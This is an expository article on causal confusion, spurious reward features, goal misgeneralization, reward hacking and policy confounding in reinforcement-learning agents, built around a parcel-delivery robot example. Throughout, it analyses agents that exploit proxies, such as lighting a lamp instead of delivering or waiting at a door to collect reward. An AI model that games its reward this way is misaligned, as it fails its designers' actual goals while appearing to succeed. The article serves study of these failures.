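# Spurious reward features and causal confusion in long-horizon planning agents

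## Spurious and causal features of reward

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a numerical reward, and a training procedure adjusts a software agent so that it collects more of that reward. Some of the features the agent encounters during training belong to what makes an outcome a success for the designer (the intended causal factor). Spurious features accompany reward in training but do nothing to bring about the intended outcome. Causal confusion is a learner's reliance on a spurious feature as if it were a cause. This reliance does little harm while the feature and success keep appearing together, but it can do great harm once the agent's own actions, or a change in its surroundings, break the correlation.

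### Agents, reward and horizon

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses actions based on what it observes. Running the policy produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum, G = Σ γᵗrₜ. The value of the policy, J(π), is the expected return. Reward is what the agent receives immediately for a state or action, while value is the total reward expected from there on, so a corridor outside a customer's door may give no reward and still have high value.

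The discount factor γ determines how much weight the agent's objective gives to future rewards. A reward t steps away has weight γᵗ, and these weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is about 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. An agent plans when it compares courses of action before taking any of them. To do this, it needs a model that predicts what follows from its actions, which is called a world model if it is learned from data. The planner runs candidate sequences of actions through the model, adds up the reward along each, and acts on the sequence with the highest total.

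Many tasks come down to one question, whether the agent succeeded. Suppose that every episode ends, that a reward of 1 arrives once if the agent succeeds and 0 otherwise, and that γ = 1. The return is then either 1 or 0, and

J(π) = 1 × P(success | π) + 0 × P(failure | π) = P(success | π).

If the only reward is a single 1 for success and γ = 1, maximising expected return is the same as maximising the probability of success. With γ below 1, a success at step T earns only γᵀ, so the objective also favours speed. If the reward repeats at every step spent in a successful state, the return measures time spent there rather than the probability of success.

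### The lamp and the do-notation

A robot delivers parcels and succeeds half the time. A lamp on its control panel lights after 95% of successes and 5% of failures, say because a slightly unreliable sensor at the customer's door controls it. In 1,000 deliveries one would expect these counts:

| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Delivery failed | 25 | 475 | 500 |

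Of the 500 deliveries with a lit lamp, 475 were successes, so P(success | lamp lit) = 0.95. The robot then gets a switch for the lamp. Turning the lamp on does not affect the parcel, so the robot still succeeds half the time, and P(success | do(lamp lit)) = 0.5. A planner that uses 0.95 as the probability of success after turning on the lamp overestimates it by 0.45.

So far the switch has only made the robot's forecast inaccurate. It does harm when the robot chooses it over something useful. Suppose the robot could use that time to check the address instead, which would raise its chance of success to 0.8. The planner predicts 0.95 for the switch and 0.8 for checking the address, so it chooses the switch, and the robot's real chance of success is 0.3 lower than it could have been.

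The "do" in the formula is notation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y | X = x) describes Y in the cases where X happened to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) describes what Y would be if an outside intervention set X to x in every case. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference with sailors and scurvy. Conditioning on fruit selects the sailors who ate fruit, who may also have been healthier for other reasons, while do(fruit) refers to a population in which every sailor has to eat it.

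One calculates such a quantity from a structural causal model, in which an equation gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. On a causal diagram, this erases the arrows that point into X. In the robot's case, one equation determines whether the delivery succeeds, and another determines the lamp from the success. Setting the lamp by hand replaces only the lamp's equation, so the answer is 0.5.

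Delivery records alone cannot show this. The same table could come from a different building, where somebody lights the lamp on half of all days and the customer's door opens on 95% of the days when the lamp is lit and on 5% of the others. In that building, pressing the switch would raise success to 0.95. Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, make the corresponding point about linear regression with a hidden common cause. If the true causal weights are β, the best predictor of the observed data has weights β + Γ, where Γ comes from the hidden cause, and a model with no hidden cause fits the observed distribution equally well. More records of the same kind would therefore not help, but pressing the switch and seeing whether the parcel is delivered would.

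An agent that chooses its own actions can sometimes intervene in its environment, which Deng and colleagues regard as the natural link between reinforcement learning and causality. They expect spurious correlations to do the most harm when the agent learns offline from a fixed dataset or cannot observe everything relevant.

### Where the mistake can sit

A planning agent may contain a policy, a world model and a reward model, which is a reward function learned from data such as human preferences or success labels. Any one of these can contain the mistake about the lamp while the others are correct.

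A policy can rely on a spurious feature even when the reward is correct. If a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 for a delivered parcel and learns by trial and error, without predicting anything, training might leave it with a rule to return to the depot when a lamp is lit. This rule works well as long as the lamp lights only after a delivery attempt. If a fault leaves the lamp on, the robot turns back with the parcel still aboard.

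For the reward model, suppose nobody can check deliveries automatically, so the designer trains a network on past records labeled by whether the delivery succeeded. The lamp alone predicts those labels with 95% accuracy, so the network may learn to give lit lamps high scores. A planner with a perfect world model would then correctly predict that the switch lights the lamp and leaves the parcel in the van, but it would choose the switch anyway because that outcome scores well. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a closely related example, in which an agent has to reach a goal cell and its movement makes ripples in water. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, but the ripples vanish wherever the agent stops.

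The fault can also lie in the world model. Here the reward function correctly rewards parcels and not lamps, but the world model has learned the 95% association as if turning on the lamp caused the parcel to arrive. When it simulates "turn on the lamp", it predicts a future in which the parcel has arrived with probability 0.95, and the reward function scores that future highly. This is a simple case of model exploitation, in which a plan scores well in the world model but badly in the real environment because the model is wrong.

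Locating the fault matters because a better reward model does not fix a planner whose world model is wrong. Counterfactual evaluation can help. It tests the same case with and without a feature to measure what that feature alone changes. For example, an evaluator can show a reward model two records of a failed delivery that differ only in whether the lamp is lit. If the score changes, the lamp is affecting a score that should depend only on the parcel. Testing a policy or a world model takes more care, because a lit lamp is evidence that a parcel has arrived, and a system that responds to it is not necessarily confused. In that case, the evaluator has to vary whether the sensor or the robot's own switch turned the lamp on.

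### Four terms that overlap

Causal confusion is a fault in what a learner has learned to rely on. Writers on AI safety use three other terms for related failures, and a single incident can fit several of them.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the training reward R the intended objective. If the agent earns little of R in a changed environment but acts capably and appears to optimise some other reward R′, they call R′ its behavioral objective. Their best-known agent, trained in the game CoinRun, ran to the end of each level, where the coin had always been during training, and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea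 beyond reinforcement learning and add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise, they would classify the error as a capability failure.

Langosco and colleagues hold that goal misgeneralization requires a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but not later. Causal confusion can lead to goal misgeneralization when a spurious feature serves as that proxy. The proxy can also be a feature that causes reward. In another of their environments, the agent gathers keys, which open the chests that carry reward, and it keeps gathering them when it already has more than it can use. Causal confusion also does not always lead to a misgeneralized goal. A robot that relies on the lamp may stall in front of an unlit one, in which case it is not competently pursuing any goal.

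Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function an agent optimises and what its designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a proxy reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of error. In misweighting, the proxy captures the right considerations in the wrong proportions. In a scope error, it measures them over too small a domain, as when a city monitors traffic speed only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. In an ontological error, it uses different considerations to stand for the same concept. Rewarding a robot for lit lamps would be an ontological error, and it need not involve a confused learner, since a designer can write that reward by hand.

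Reward hacking is gaining measured reward in a way that fails the intended task. Skalse and colleagues give a formal version in terms of pairs of reward functions. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that an improvement on one measure is a loss on the other. Compare a robot that drives out as usual with one that switches on the lamp and stays in the depot. On a reward for lit lamps they earn 0.5 and 1; on a reward for parcels, 0.5 and 0. The pair is hackable.

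Some misspecified rewards are harmless in this sense. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one, even though it omits the kitchen. A reward that counts only the attic can, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Such omissions are safe only if the policies under comparison are limited. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is allowed, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

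*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser standard. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward, and calls the proxy hackable if optimising it can yield less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as J(π*) < J(π_ref), where J is value under the true reward, π* is optimal for the proxy and π_ref is the base policy. By this test, the robot that stays in the depot is hacking, since it delivers nothing, whereas the base policy delivered half. A robot that lights the lamp and then drives out as before is not hacking, although it also earns the full lamp reward.

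Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, make the usual distinction between reward hacking, which exploits a misspecified objective, and misgeneralisation, which extrapolates possibly correct feedback in an unintended way. The distinction is less clear when the reward is itself a learned model. A reward model that has learned a spurious feature is causally confused, and it is also a misspecified reward for any agent that later optimises it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use the term reward misidentification for the result, in which the learned reward has low error on test data but optimising it gives poor performance under the true reward. They distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation because in goal misgeneralisation the true reward signal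 is present throughout training.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes such a reward as a mixture,

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that the preference data reward, and α between 0 and 1 measures alignment. Applied to the robot, q is delivery and s is the lit lamp. If the switch is free, any α below 1 is enough to make the robot use it. Whether it also stops delivering depends on cost. Say that driving out costs 0.1. With the lamp already on, the trip adds 0.5α − 0.1 to the robot's reward, so it stays in the depot whenever α is below 0.2, even though the trip is worth 0.4 to the designer.

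### Origin of the term

The phrase "causal confusion" comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), where it described a problem in behavioral cloning rather than in reward. In behavioral cloning, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert observed. In the paper's example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the indicator is on, so it predicts the recorded braking well but drives badly. An identical network with the dashboard masked out attends to the road and drives well.

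De Haan and colleagues treated worse performance with more information as the telltale symptom of causal confusion. They pointed to earlier driving results by Wang and colleagues, in which a policy with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out expert data better than one without, but had about twice as many collisions when it drove (6.49 against 3.38). Wang and colleagues did not run the comparison to test for causal confusion, so it is only suggestive evidence.

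The May 2019 preprint by de Haan and colleagues used "causal confusion" to describe cloned policies that fail because they misidentify the causes of expert actions. The final version uses "causal misidentification" in the text but keeps "causal confusion" in the title. Later writers, including Tien and colleagues, extended "causal confusion" to misidentifying the causes of reward.

"Causal overfitting" does not appear to be an established term. Vankadara and colleagues use "benign causal overfitting" for cases in regression where a causal model needs no regularisation, or even a negative amount. The nearest settled term is probably "observational overfitting", from *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for an agent that mistakenly correlates reward with irrelevant features of its observations. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) lists overfitting and causal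 misidentification as separate risks. The distinction is useful because ordinary overfitting shows up as a gap in performance between training data and fresh data from the same source, while causal misidentification may not. The lamp would pass that check, because it predicts success just as well in next week's records as in last week's, as long as nobody has touched the switch.

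## Theory of how training makes incidental features look causal

The lamp in the delivery example incorrectly indicated whether the parcel had been delivered in 50 of 1,000 records, so a learner rewarded for parcels had some evidence that the lamp and delivery were different things. Training often contains no such cases. If the lamp lit after every delivery and at no other time, and the robot could not operate it directly, a reward for parcels and a reward for lit lamps would be equal in every episode, and further training in that building could not separate the two.

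### Two rewards that agree in training

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, state the problem formally. Let R be the true reward, E the set of training environments and E′ a set of test environments that differ from them. Write π^R for a policy that maximises R. An agent with policy π undergoes goal misgeneralization if some other reward function R′ exists such that

π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R in E, but

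π ≈ π^R′ and π ≉ π^R in E′.

The agent behaves as if it is maximising R′ in both sets of environments, but this matches maximising R only in training. In CoinRun, R gives a reward of 1 for touching the coin, and R′ gives a reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand end of the level. The coin is always at that end in the training environments E, so the two rewards agree there.

Training reward cannot separate R from R′ if they give the same numbers in every state the agent can reach during training. A standard training algorithm receives only a number for each step, not the designer's reason for it, so two runs with the same random seed, one using R and one using R′, make the same updates and end with the same policy. For example, a designer who meant "get the coin" would get the same agent as one who meant "go right" if their rewards matched in all of those states.

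The agent's behaviour in E′ then depends on the solutions its network and training algorithm favour, usually called their inductive biases. Armstrong and colleagues hold that an AI system selects the simplest goal compatible with its data. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy when the proxy uses simpler features than the intended objective or is rewarded more often. Since "simpler" depends on the network and the algorithm, neither claim is enough to predict which proxy a given agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues also require training to be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, because otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions and simply fails in new environments. They regard varied training and the existence of a proxy as necessary but not sufficient.

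The formal definition has a weakness, which is that a suitable R′ is too easy to find. For any deterministic policy, one can write a reward that pays 1 whenever the agent does what that policy does. A robot that stalls in front of an unlit lamp is then a perfect maximiser of a reward for stalling. Langosco and colleagues avoid this by comparing two explanations of the agent's behaviour. One treats it as an "agent" that pursues some reward function, the other as a "device" that runs some policy without optimising anything. With prior weights η over reward functions R and devices d, a trajectory τ has probability

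p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) under the first explanation, and

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d) under the second.

They diagnose goal misgeneralization when reward in the test environment is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. A reward for stalling would have little prior weight, so it would hardly raise p_agt. However, the diagnosis depends on the priors. One natural way to define p(τ | R) is to train many agents on R and record what they do, but this takes too much computation to be practical.

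### How a policy creates its own correlations

In CoinRun, the researchers built the correlation into the training levels, but an agent can also create one through its own behaviour. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses the term policy confounding for a correlation between observations and reward that exists only because the agent keeps to its usual policy. The paper's example is an imaginary office robot that fetches coffee along a direct corridor and enters the printer room only to make copies. The robot can therefore infer its task from the room and ignore the order. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot heads to the coffee machine through the printer room and returns with a photocopy.

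Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze, a small grid with two goals at the far end. At the start, the agent receives a green or purple signal that indicates which goal is correct. The reward is +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent observes its location at every step but the signal only at the start. Its input includes past observations, so it can in principle keep using the signal. As it learns the shortest routes, it can settle on one path for green and another for purple.

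Once the agent chooses its path based on the signal, its location can replace the signal. Suppose green and purple signals are equally common, and the agent takes the upper path with probability p after green and 1 − p after purple. By Bayes' rule, P(green | upper path) = p, so changing the policy alone, with the maze unchanged, changes how well location predicts the signal. If the agent chooses its path at random, p = 0.5 and its location carries no information about the signal. At p = 0.99, an agent on the upper path has seen green 99% of the time, and at p = 1 the signal is redundant.

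Suau and colleagues formalize this by describing each state as a list of variables. In the maze, the list is the whole history of signals, locations and actions. A state representation Φ keeps some of the variables and drops the rest. It is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to determine the reward and the probabilities of their own next values, in every state and for every action. A Markov representation is minimal if removing any one of its variables would make it non-Markov. In the maze, the minimal representation is the initial signal and the current location.

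A representation is π-Markov if it meets the same conditions only in the states that policy π visits and for the actions π takes there. Because this requirement is weaker, Suau and colleagues can prove that every minimal representation has a π-Markov counterpart with no more variables, and in some cases fewer. A policy of always standing still needs no variables, since the agent's situation never changes. Under the optimal policy in the maze, location alone is enough from the first step onwards.

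The do-notation expresses what has gone wrong. A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the corresponding probabilities of the next state differ. The left side is the reward in those states with the values Φ(s) that the policy actually visits. On the right, do(Φ(s)) sets the variables to these values and takes in every state that shares them, visited or not. At the green goal, the optimal policy always earns +1. If someone places the agent at the green goal, it earns +1 or −1, because the signal may have been purple.

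If a π-Markov representation needs fewer variables than a minimal Markov representation, then the policy π confounds it. The proof of this theorem is by contradiction. Without confounding, the smaller representation would predict rewards and transitions correctly in all states. It would therefore be Markov, so the larger one could not be minimal.

On a causal diagram, the correlation in the maze runs along this path:

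location ← first action ← signal ← correct goal → reward.

This is a backdoor path, meaning that it begins with an arrow pointing into location and so produces a correlation that location does not cause. The policy creates the arrow from the signal to the agent's first action, so choosing that action at random would break the path. Location also affects reward directly, because the agent has to stand on a goal to get any reward, but its use as evidence of which goal is correct is spurious.

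In the maze, the agent drops a variable that it needs. An agent can also come to rely on a variable that it never needed, like the lamp. Suau and colleagues show this with an example called Watch the Time, in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal worth +1 and loses 0.1 for each pink cell it steps on. It observes its location and a clock. Because it always starts in the same cell and follows the same route, its location can be inferred from the clock, and the optimal policy can choose actions using the clock alone. The example draws on *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, which found that agents used game timers and background clouds as cues for their actions.

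### Evidence from small grids

Suau and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training agents in the original maze with PPO, a widely used algorithm that updates a policy on data the policy has just collected. They then tested the agents in a maze with an icy patch in the middle, which makes agents on either path slip to the other. The correct goal is worth 2 more than the wrong one, which equals the penalty for 20 steps, so an agent that still used the signal would have good reason to cross back. Over 10 random seeds, average return in the icy maze at first rose along with training return, then fell as the agents committed to their preferred paths and those moved by the ice could no longer choose the correct goal.

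A fall in return could have other causes, so the researchers also ran a counterfactual evaluation. They gave the policy network the same stack of past observations twice, once with the signal flipped, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the agents were using the signal near the goals, in the top right of the maze, where flipping it had a large effect. That effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared after 100,000, while the effect at the starting cell kept growing.

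The same rise and fall appeared in two other grids:

- In Key2Door, the agent collects a key near one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. In training it always starts near the key, so by the third cell its location implies that it has the key. In the test it starts in the second-to-last cell without one.
- In Diversion, the agent observes eight bits, seven for its column and one for its row. Its usual route stays in the top row, so it can ignore the row bit until a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row.

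Diversion shows that policy confounding does not depend on a need for memory, since the agent can see its full state at every step. All three grids are teaching examples, though, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strong the effect is in realistic settings. As indirect evidence, they cite Lan and colleagues, who found that well-trained agents in simulated robotics tasks performed badly when they started from states outside their usual trajectories.

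### When the habit forms

Narrow experience is the best-supported condition. Suau and colleagues also trained agents with DQN, which learns from a buffer of past experience generated by a mixture of older policies. DQN performed optimally in both versions of all three grids with a buffer of 100,000 experiences, but its return in the icy maze declined when the buffer held only the last 10,000. Buffer size affected the other two grids similarly. This is stronger evidence than the contrast between DQN and PPO because only the buffer size changed, whereas the two algorithms differ in many respects.

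Determinism narrows experience further, because a fixed policy in a predictable environment keeps producing the same trajectories. Random actions during training weakened the effect in the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion but did not remove it in Key2Door. The corridor's layout may explain the exception. Suau later calculated that, in a similar corridor, even an agent that moves left or right at random has the key on 83% of its visits to the cell before the door.

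Past actions also have to shape later observations. In the maze, the first move determines which path the agent is on, so every later location carries information about the signal. If an outside process moved the agent to a random cell at each step, its location would carry no information about the signal.

The last condition is some pressure towards simple representations. A neural network can learn to ignore an input, whereas a lookup table keeps a separate entry for every state. Suau and colleagues suggest that forgetting contributes, because after an agent commits to a policy, its training data contain almost no cases in which the ignored input matters, and the network loses what it learned from earlier cases. They therefore expect the problem mostly near the end of training. If it occurs earlier, it may also keep the agent from improving.

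An agent with such a habit has arguably made no mistake, because following the path and following the signal earn exactly the same return in the original maze, and the habit needs less memory. Suau and colleagues accept that habits of this kind can be useful when memory, computing power or data are limited, but they argue that the test does not require the agent to handle anything new. The ice changes how the agent moves, but every resulting trajectory was possible in the original maze, where the agent could have learned what to do on it. They call handling such trajectories out-of-trajectory generalization, and distinguish it from handling a wet floor on which the office robot has never driven.

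The objection is correct about training, so one cannot detect the habit from training return. Whether the habit is worth having depends on how often something pushes the agent off its path. If that happens in a fraction ε of episodes and the agent then goes to the wrong goal, it loses up to 2ε per episode on average. At ε = 0.01 this is 0.02, less than the penalty for a single step. The habit could well be worth having in the maze, but it would not be in a setting where a wrong turn does far more harm than a wrong goal does here.

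### Why the advantage function weakens the effect

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, traces part of the problem to a detail of policy-gradient methods such as PPO. These methods adjust the probability of each sampled action in proportion to a weight. The weight can be Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, but more often it is the advantage, A = Q − V, where V is the expected return from state s under the current policy. Subtracting V reduces noise in the updates without changing their expected value.

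Suppose that the estimate of V uses only the variables in Φ. It is then an average of Q over all state-action pairs that look the same under Φ, weighted by how often each occurs. Write P for the share of the pair (s, a) among them, and Q̃ for the average Q of the others. Then V = PQ + (1 − P)Q̃, and

A = Q − V = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃).

A pair that dominates the data has P close to 1, so its weight is close to 0. A rare pair keeps almost the full difference between its return and that of the others.

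Suau calculates the weights for a version of Key2Door in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for opening the door with the key, 0 for opening it without the key, and a penalty of 0.01 for each step. The agent is in the cell before the door, and its representation contains only its location.

| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key in this cell | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
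|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The corresponding Q-values are 1 and 0 in every row. A sample of moving right without the key therefore adds nothing to the update when Q is the weight, although it is the sample that shows why the key matters. If the advantage is the weight instead, the same sample strongly lowers the probability of moving right.

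With unlimited data the choice would make no difference, because the expected update is the same, but training uses small batches. When the agent takes the best action 80% of the time, it arrives in this cell without the key on only 0.3% of visits. Even if all 32 samples in a batch came from this cell, about 91% of batches would include only visits with the key. Updates weighted by Q would keep reinforcing "move right here", which makes visits without the key even rarer.

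In the experiments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions of all three grids, while agents trained on Q-values did badly in the test versions. Suau reports similar results for REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

These results seem to conflict with *Bad Habits*, where PPO failed even though it uses advantages by default. Suau attributes that failure to normalisation. Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. When a batch is almost all common pairs with weights near 0, rescaling makes those weights large again. In Key2Door, agents trained with normalisation did badly in the test version, as expected if Suau is right.

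In the Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages kept using a variety of paths, while those trained on Q-values settled on one path per signal, so some of the benefit of using advantages may have come from broader experience and not directly from the reweighting. The formula also assumes that Q comes at least partly from observed returns. If a network with the same representation estimated Q as well, the theorem would no longer hold in its current form. Suau claims only that advantages can reduce policy confounding, not that they guarantee a causal representation, and draws no conclusion about more complex environments.

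### What robustness requires

Policy confounding arises when an agent needs to do well only in a narrow range of situations. Conversely, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well across a wide enough range must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

In this setup, the agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Its regret δ is the difference between the best achievable expected utility and its own. Local interventions can change the environment. Each alters one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by fixing its value, shifting an object's position or turning every yes into a no. A mixture applies each of several interventions with a given probability. The agent knows which mixture is in force and chooses a policy for it.

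The first theorem states that an agent's optimal policies for all such mixtures are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of every variable that influences utility. The second allows regret of up to δ, which makes the reconstruction approximate. The error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing. A third theorem states that, conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

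The two buildings with identical delivery records show why this works. In the first building, a delivery lights the lamp. In the second, lighting the lamp gets someone to open the customer's door. An agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether a parcel arrived. It knows that somebody either switched on the lamp, with probability q, or made the delivery fail, with probability 1 − q, but it doesn't observe which happened.

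In the second building, "delivered" is correct with probability 0.95q and "failed" with probability 1 − 0.95q, so the best guess switches from "failed" to "delivered" when q passes 1/1.9, or about 0.53. In the first building, "delivered" is correct with probability only 0.5q, so "failed" is the better guess for every q below 1. The value of q at which an optimal agent changes its guess therefore reveals P(delivered | do(lamp lit)), which nobody could calculate from the records. Richens and Everitt prove their result by locating many such values and rebuilding the model from them. At q = 0.6, an agent that used the second building's model in the first would guess "delivered" and be right 30% of the time, when "failed" would be right 70% of the time.

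The assumptions determine how much this result says about real agents:

- The range of shifts is very large. It includes all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables, even variables the agent does not observe. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to imply a less complete model.
- The best policy has to differ between at least some environments. Otherwise an agent could be robust without knowing anything about them.
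- The theorems hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions need finely tuned probabilities, as when a variable changes only the spread of the utility and never its average.
- The agent's decision must not affect utility by way of the environment. This allows tasks such as classification but excludes Markov decision processes, and with them a robot that moves parcels and presses switches.

The result is stronger because it assumes the agent knows the shift. Adapting to an unannounced shift is harder, so it requires at least the same knowledge. The agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its policies across shifts contain the same information as one. It need not have a separate component that stores the model.

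The exclusion of agents that act on their environment is the most serious gap for planning. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be removed, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version without it that also applies to sequential tasks with partial observation. The extension requires prior knowledge, at least in the form Ceriscioli and Mohan gave it in a workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025). Their algorithm must be given the variables that the decision affects directly and the probabilities of those effects. For the delivery robot, that would include the immediate effect of pressing the switch.

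Related theorems assume varied goals instead of a changing environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent in a fixed, fully observed environment can achieve low regret on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals only if it has an accurate model of what follows from each action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result and reports that the error of the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the goals require. Halving the error therefore requires quadrupling n. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent knows its task or environment in advance, and examines what its memory must then contain.

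None of these theorems implies that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine, however strong the incentive. Agents with one goal and one habitual route, like those in the Frozen T-Maze, also do not meet the theorems' conditions. The result guarantees that an agent that has misread the lamp will incur a loss under some intervention, but that intervention may never occur in use.

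The theorems also take the utility function as given. They imply that an agent that robustly maximises R′ has a good causal model of whatever influences R′. For example, a robot that competently pursues lit lamps in every building would have to know what lights them. Robust competence is therefore evidence that an agent's world model is accurate, but it doesn't show that the agent has the right goal.

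## Theory of how the planning horizon enlarges small errors

An agent with an accurate world model can still do badly if its reward function is slightly wrong, and a longer planning horizon can make the mistake more harmful. If the reward function is off by at most η in any state, the value it implies for a policy is off by at most η/(1 − γ), because the error can recur at every step. An error of 0.1 can therefore change a policy's value by as much as 1 at an effective horizon of 10 steps and by as much as 10 at a horizon of 100. True rewards also add up over a longer horizon, so the larger error would matter little if the agent could collect true rewards as often as erroneous ones, but in many tasks it cannot.

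### Rewarding the means as well as the end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies reward functions that credit an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. Its first example is an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if Alice likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and only wants to be healthy. Her choice looks the same in both cases, so the assistant can mistake eating vegetables for an end when it is only a means.

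To define this mistake, Marklund and colleagues measure a policy by its long-run average reward per step. Let r be the true reward and r\* the highest average that any policy can achieve. The value V\*(s) of a state s is then the expected sum of r − r\* over all future steps, starting from s and following the best policy. A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward with value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

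for some c > 0, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The degree of conflation, β, is the weight of value in the mixture. The constants c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which does not change which policies maximise it.

Their main example has three states. For the delivery robot, these could be waiting at the depot, standing at a customer's door and handing over the parcel.

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
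|---|---|---|---|
| Common state (depot) | 0 | Reaches the door with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal (door) | −1 | Hands over the parcel | Remains |
| Terminal goal (handover) | M | Returns to the depot | Returns to the depot |

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a robot that always moves spends an average of 100 steps at the depot per delivery. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 0 − 1 + 20 = 19, so the robot averages 19/102, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best any policy can do. Suppose the proxy gives +1 at the door and is correct everywhere else. The cycle then scores 21/102, or about 0.21 per step, while a robot that stays at the door scores 1 per step. A planner that maximises the proxy therefore drives to the door and never hands over the parcel. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this environment.

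The error of 2 at the door is small compared with the 20 for a delivery, but large compared with the average reward from deliveries, which is about 0.2 per step. The average is this low because the robot can spend at most 1/102 of its time handing over parcels, whereas it can spend all its time at the door. Staying there yields more proxy reward than delivering whenever the proxy gives the door more than 20/101, or about 0.198.

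Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that weighs all future steps equally. Adding a discount factor to their example shows how much the horizon matters:

| Effective horizon (steps) | Proxy reward at the door above which staying wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 |
| No discounting | 0.20 |

With a proxy reward of +1, the robot switches from delivering parcels to standing at the door at a horizon of about 24 steps. A robot with a shorter horizon has the same faulty reward function but still delivers parcels as intended, because it gives little weight to the reward it could collect by standing at the door for a long time. A test with a short-horizon agent would therefore not have revealed the error.

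The +1 at the door corresponds to a β of about 0.10, and in this environment any β above about 0.061 is enough to keep the robot there. Theorem 1 shows that in the three-state example, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the extended 2025 version, Marklund and colleagues prove this for ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary, since for β = 0.1 they require M > 900, although M = 20 was enough above.

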